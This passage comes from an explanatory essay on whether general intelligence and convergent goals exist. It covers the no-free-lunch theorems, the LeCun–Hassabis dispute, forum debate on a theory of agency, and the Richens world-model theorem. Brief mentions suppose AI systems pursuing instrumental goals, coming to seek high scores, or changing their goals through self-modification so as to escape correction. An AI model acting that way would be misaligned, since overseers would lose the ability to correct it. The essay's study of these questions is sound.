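They associate realism with the fear that advanced AI will develop universal instrumental goals. But instrumental convergence doesn't depend on realism, since two machines with completely different skills could both need electricity. Realism also doesn't imply that final goals converge. Even if there is only one kind of intelligence, it could serve opposite goals, as the route-finding program did for the van's two owners.

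### No free lunch

A mathematical objection to general intelligence comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and others began publishing in the 1990s. Roughly, the theorems show that all learning methods do equally well on average across all possible problems.

Suppose a forecaster sees today's weather and has to predict tomorrow's. In some places the weather always stays the same, and in others it always changes. The table shows how often two simple rules are right.

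| Rule | Steady places | Changing places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the same weather | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Predict the opposite weather | 0% | 100% | 50% |

If both kinds of place are equally common, neither rule is better than tossing a coin. But if nine places in ten are steady, the first rule is right 90 percent of the time and the second only 10 percent.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a larger example, in which someone predicts whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty on each of three mornings. There are eight possible sequences of breakfasts and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method gets all three mornings right in one sequence, two right in three sequences, one right in three sequences, and none right in one, so its average accuracy across the eight sequences is one half. They point out that treating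 the sequences as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because two tasty breakfasts then don't make a third any more likely.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems are not a reason to adopt this assumption, which he uses as a tool for proofs. He concludes that we can't justify any learning method without assuming something about the problems it will face.

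Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods do equally well on a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set contains every reshuffling of each problem. For a hiker looking for the highest point on a map, this would mean that every rearrangement of the map's heights was as likely as the original. Most rearrangements would have no pattern to follow, but real hills have slopes, so walking uphill usually helps. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people care about are unlikely to meet the condition.

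Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems share a simple structure that one learner can exploit. Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings of bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more, but real data usually compress well. In one test, they turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned useful patterns, although the images looked nothing like photographs.

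The dispute became public in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes an exchange between LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun said human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialize somewhat, but said that brains and large AI models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

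LeCun and three colleagues responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say that what a brain could do with unlimited resources doesn't matter, because a real brain can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They add that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. The energy argument overlooks how much tasks have in common, since someone who learns arithmetic once can use it in many trades. LeCun and his colleagues themselves want AI that can quickly learn any important task, so part of the disagreement is over the word "general".

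The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a theory that predicts which learners will succeed in every conceivable world. A theory of minds in our world is still possible, and it might predict that successful learners will share certain assumptions, such as that simple patterns tend to continue. Minds that converge in how they learn could still have different goals, just as two forecasters who both expect tomorrow's weather to be like today's may disagree about whether they want rain.

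### Several confusions or one missing theory?

Researchers who study the mathematics of agents often say that "we are confused about agency". The forum essay *We are confused about agency* argues that this is probably the wrong diagnosis, though its author is only about 65 percent confident. Statistics, economics, game theory and computer science already have powerful ideas about agents, and many of these ideas fit together. The author compares agency to life. Evolution and thermodynamics apply to all living things, but much of biology consists of mechanisms specific to particular organisms.

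On this view, researchers should work on specific problems that matter for safety, such as how to build a powerful learning system whose knowledge people can read, and what it would mean for a system to reliably let people correct it. Neither problem requires a sharp definition of an agent. In reply to a commenter's list of examples, the author counts a worm and Amazon as agents but not evolution, and says the label is only sometimes useful for the United Kingdom.

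Another commenter replies that the standard theory, in which agents maximize expected utility, has anomalies that point to a better framework. The commenter compares this to physics before Einstein, when physicists could have said that their equations for space and time worked well apart from a few specific puzzles. The author answers that physics is a special case. There may be an elegant theory of ideal agents, but there is no particular reason to expect one for agents with limited time and memory. The author also sees AI safety as more like landing on the moon than discovering relativity.

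One objection to the moon comparison is that the engineers who built the rockets already understood the relevant physics, while AI safety researchers may lack a comparable understanding of intelligence. Similarly, after Linnaeus classified living things in the eighteenth century, a naturalist could have thought biology was in good order, with no idea that evolution and genetics were missing. But such examples can't show that agency also has a unifying theory waiting to be discovered, since some fields gained one and others only accumulated separate findings.

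The author also says that designers don't have to understand every possible mind, just as programmers can write a program they can verify without being able to verify every program. A commenter replies that a mind able to change itself may discard the parts its designers understood, so they would need a fairly general account of minds to know which parts will last. If the commenter is right, even someone who cares about only one AI system needs some general theory, at least of how goals survive self-modification.

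### A theorem about knowledge

A middle course is to prove theorems about one feature of intelligence at a time. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. "World model" has several meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, but in this theorem it means an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

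The theorem has four main conditions:

1. The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
2. The agent always sees which state it is in.
3. The agent doesn't act at random.
4. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

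In the proof, we extract the model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70 percent of the time, but we don't know this. We tell the robot to push the door ten times, and to commit in advance to one of two results: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. When r is 6, the second result is more likely (65 percent). When r is 7, the first is (62 percent). A perfect robot therefore switches from the second result to the first when r goes from 6 to 7, and from this we can infer that its push works about 70 percent of the time. A robot that didn't know this rate couldn't switch at the right point.

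If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points. With 10,001 steps, it is at most 0.75 points. This amounts to a convergence result, because the probabilities we recover from two agents that both meet the 101-step standard can't differ by more than about 15 points, however different the agents' designs.

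The agents could still disagree badly about rare events. If an accident has a probability of 0.1 percent, the 101-step agent's estimate could be off by almost 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the true value.

The theorem from Richens and colleagues does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. To get through a door right away, a robot needs to know that pushing works better than pulling, but not how often either works. Richens and colleagues also suggest that their theorem might explain the evolution of planning and imagination without giving social life a special role, which would fit the solitary octopus.

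### How far the theorem reaches

Two papers from 2026 test the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything, provided that δ is below 1/2. Otherwise, an agent could toss a coin at every either-or choice and reveal nothing. But the extension requires goals to be about what is really happening. If they concern only what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world. For example, an agent that sees the same blank screen in every state could satisfy every achievable goal about its screen without learning anything.

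The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent of a simple, memoryless kind can't keep its failure rate below any fixed limit as goals get longer, because small errors add up. An agent that does each step 99 percent as well as the best agent does 100 independent steps about 37 percent as well, and 1,000 steps less than 0.01 percent as well. Lu and colleagues therefore look for the parts of the environment that an agent must understand to succeed at particular tasks. An agent that reliably shops online has to know what happens when it logs in and pays, but could be wrong about the rest of the website.

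Richens and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

The theorem supports the idea that capable systems come to share a picture of the world, but it is compatible with any final goal. The agent in the theorem receives its goals from outside and has to be good at all of them, whether they involve opening the door or keeping it shut. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's behavior contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

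### What a theory of goals would have to predict

Like this theorem, the Legg-Hutter measure and Hochberg's equations take the goal as an input. To help answer whether goals converge, a theory would instead have to use a system's starting point and the pressures that shaped it to predict what the system ends up pursuing for its own sake.

A theory of goals would also have to distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. Richens and colleagues point out that researchers can work out an agent's goal from its behavior and environment, but generally need to see the agent in several environments to determine the goal fully. For example, someone who takes the train to work every day may love trains or hate parking, and we could find out by offering them a free parking space. The theory should likewise predict what a system will do once something it has been pursuing stops being useful.

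The theory would need to include its limits too. "Intelligent systems tend to want knowledge" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that models will all come to seek high scores, wherever they started, if the variety of their training tasks exceeds a certain threshold, and that models trained on only one kind of task will not. Apollo Research's mathematical work on training pressures is a step toward such claims, though only for one kind of system. A full theory would also predict whether the goal survives when the system learns new concepts or rewrites itself.

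A theory of intelligence might not have to cover animals such as crows if it only needs to predict the next few models from a handful of companies. A good theory of training could be enough for that. But a claim about every superintelligence, including those built by methods nobody has thought of yet, has to rest on causes that don't depend on how networks are trained. Animals are useful for finding those causes because their intelligence evolved without anyone training it.
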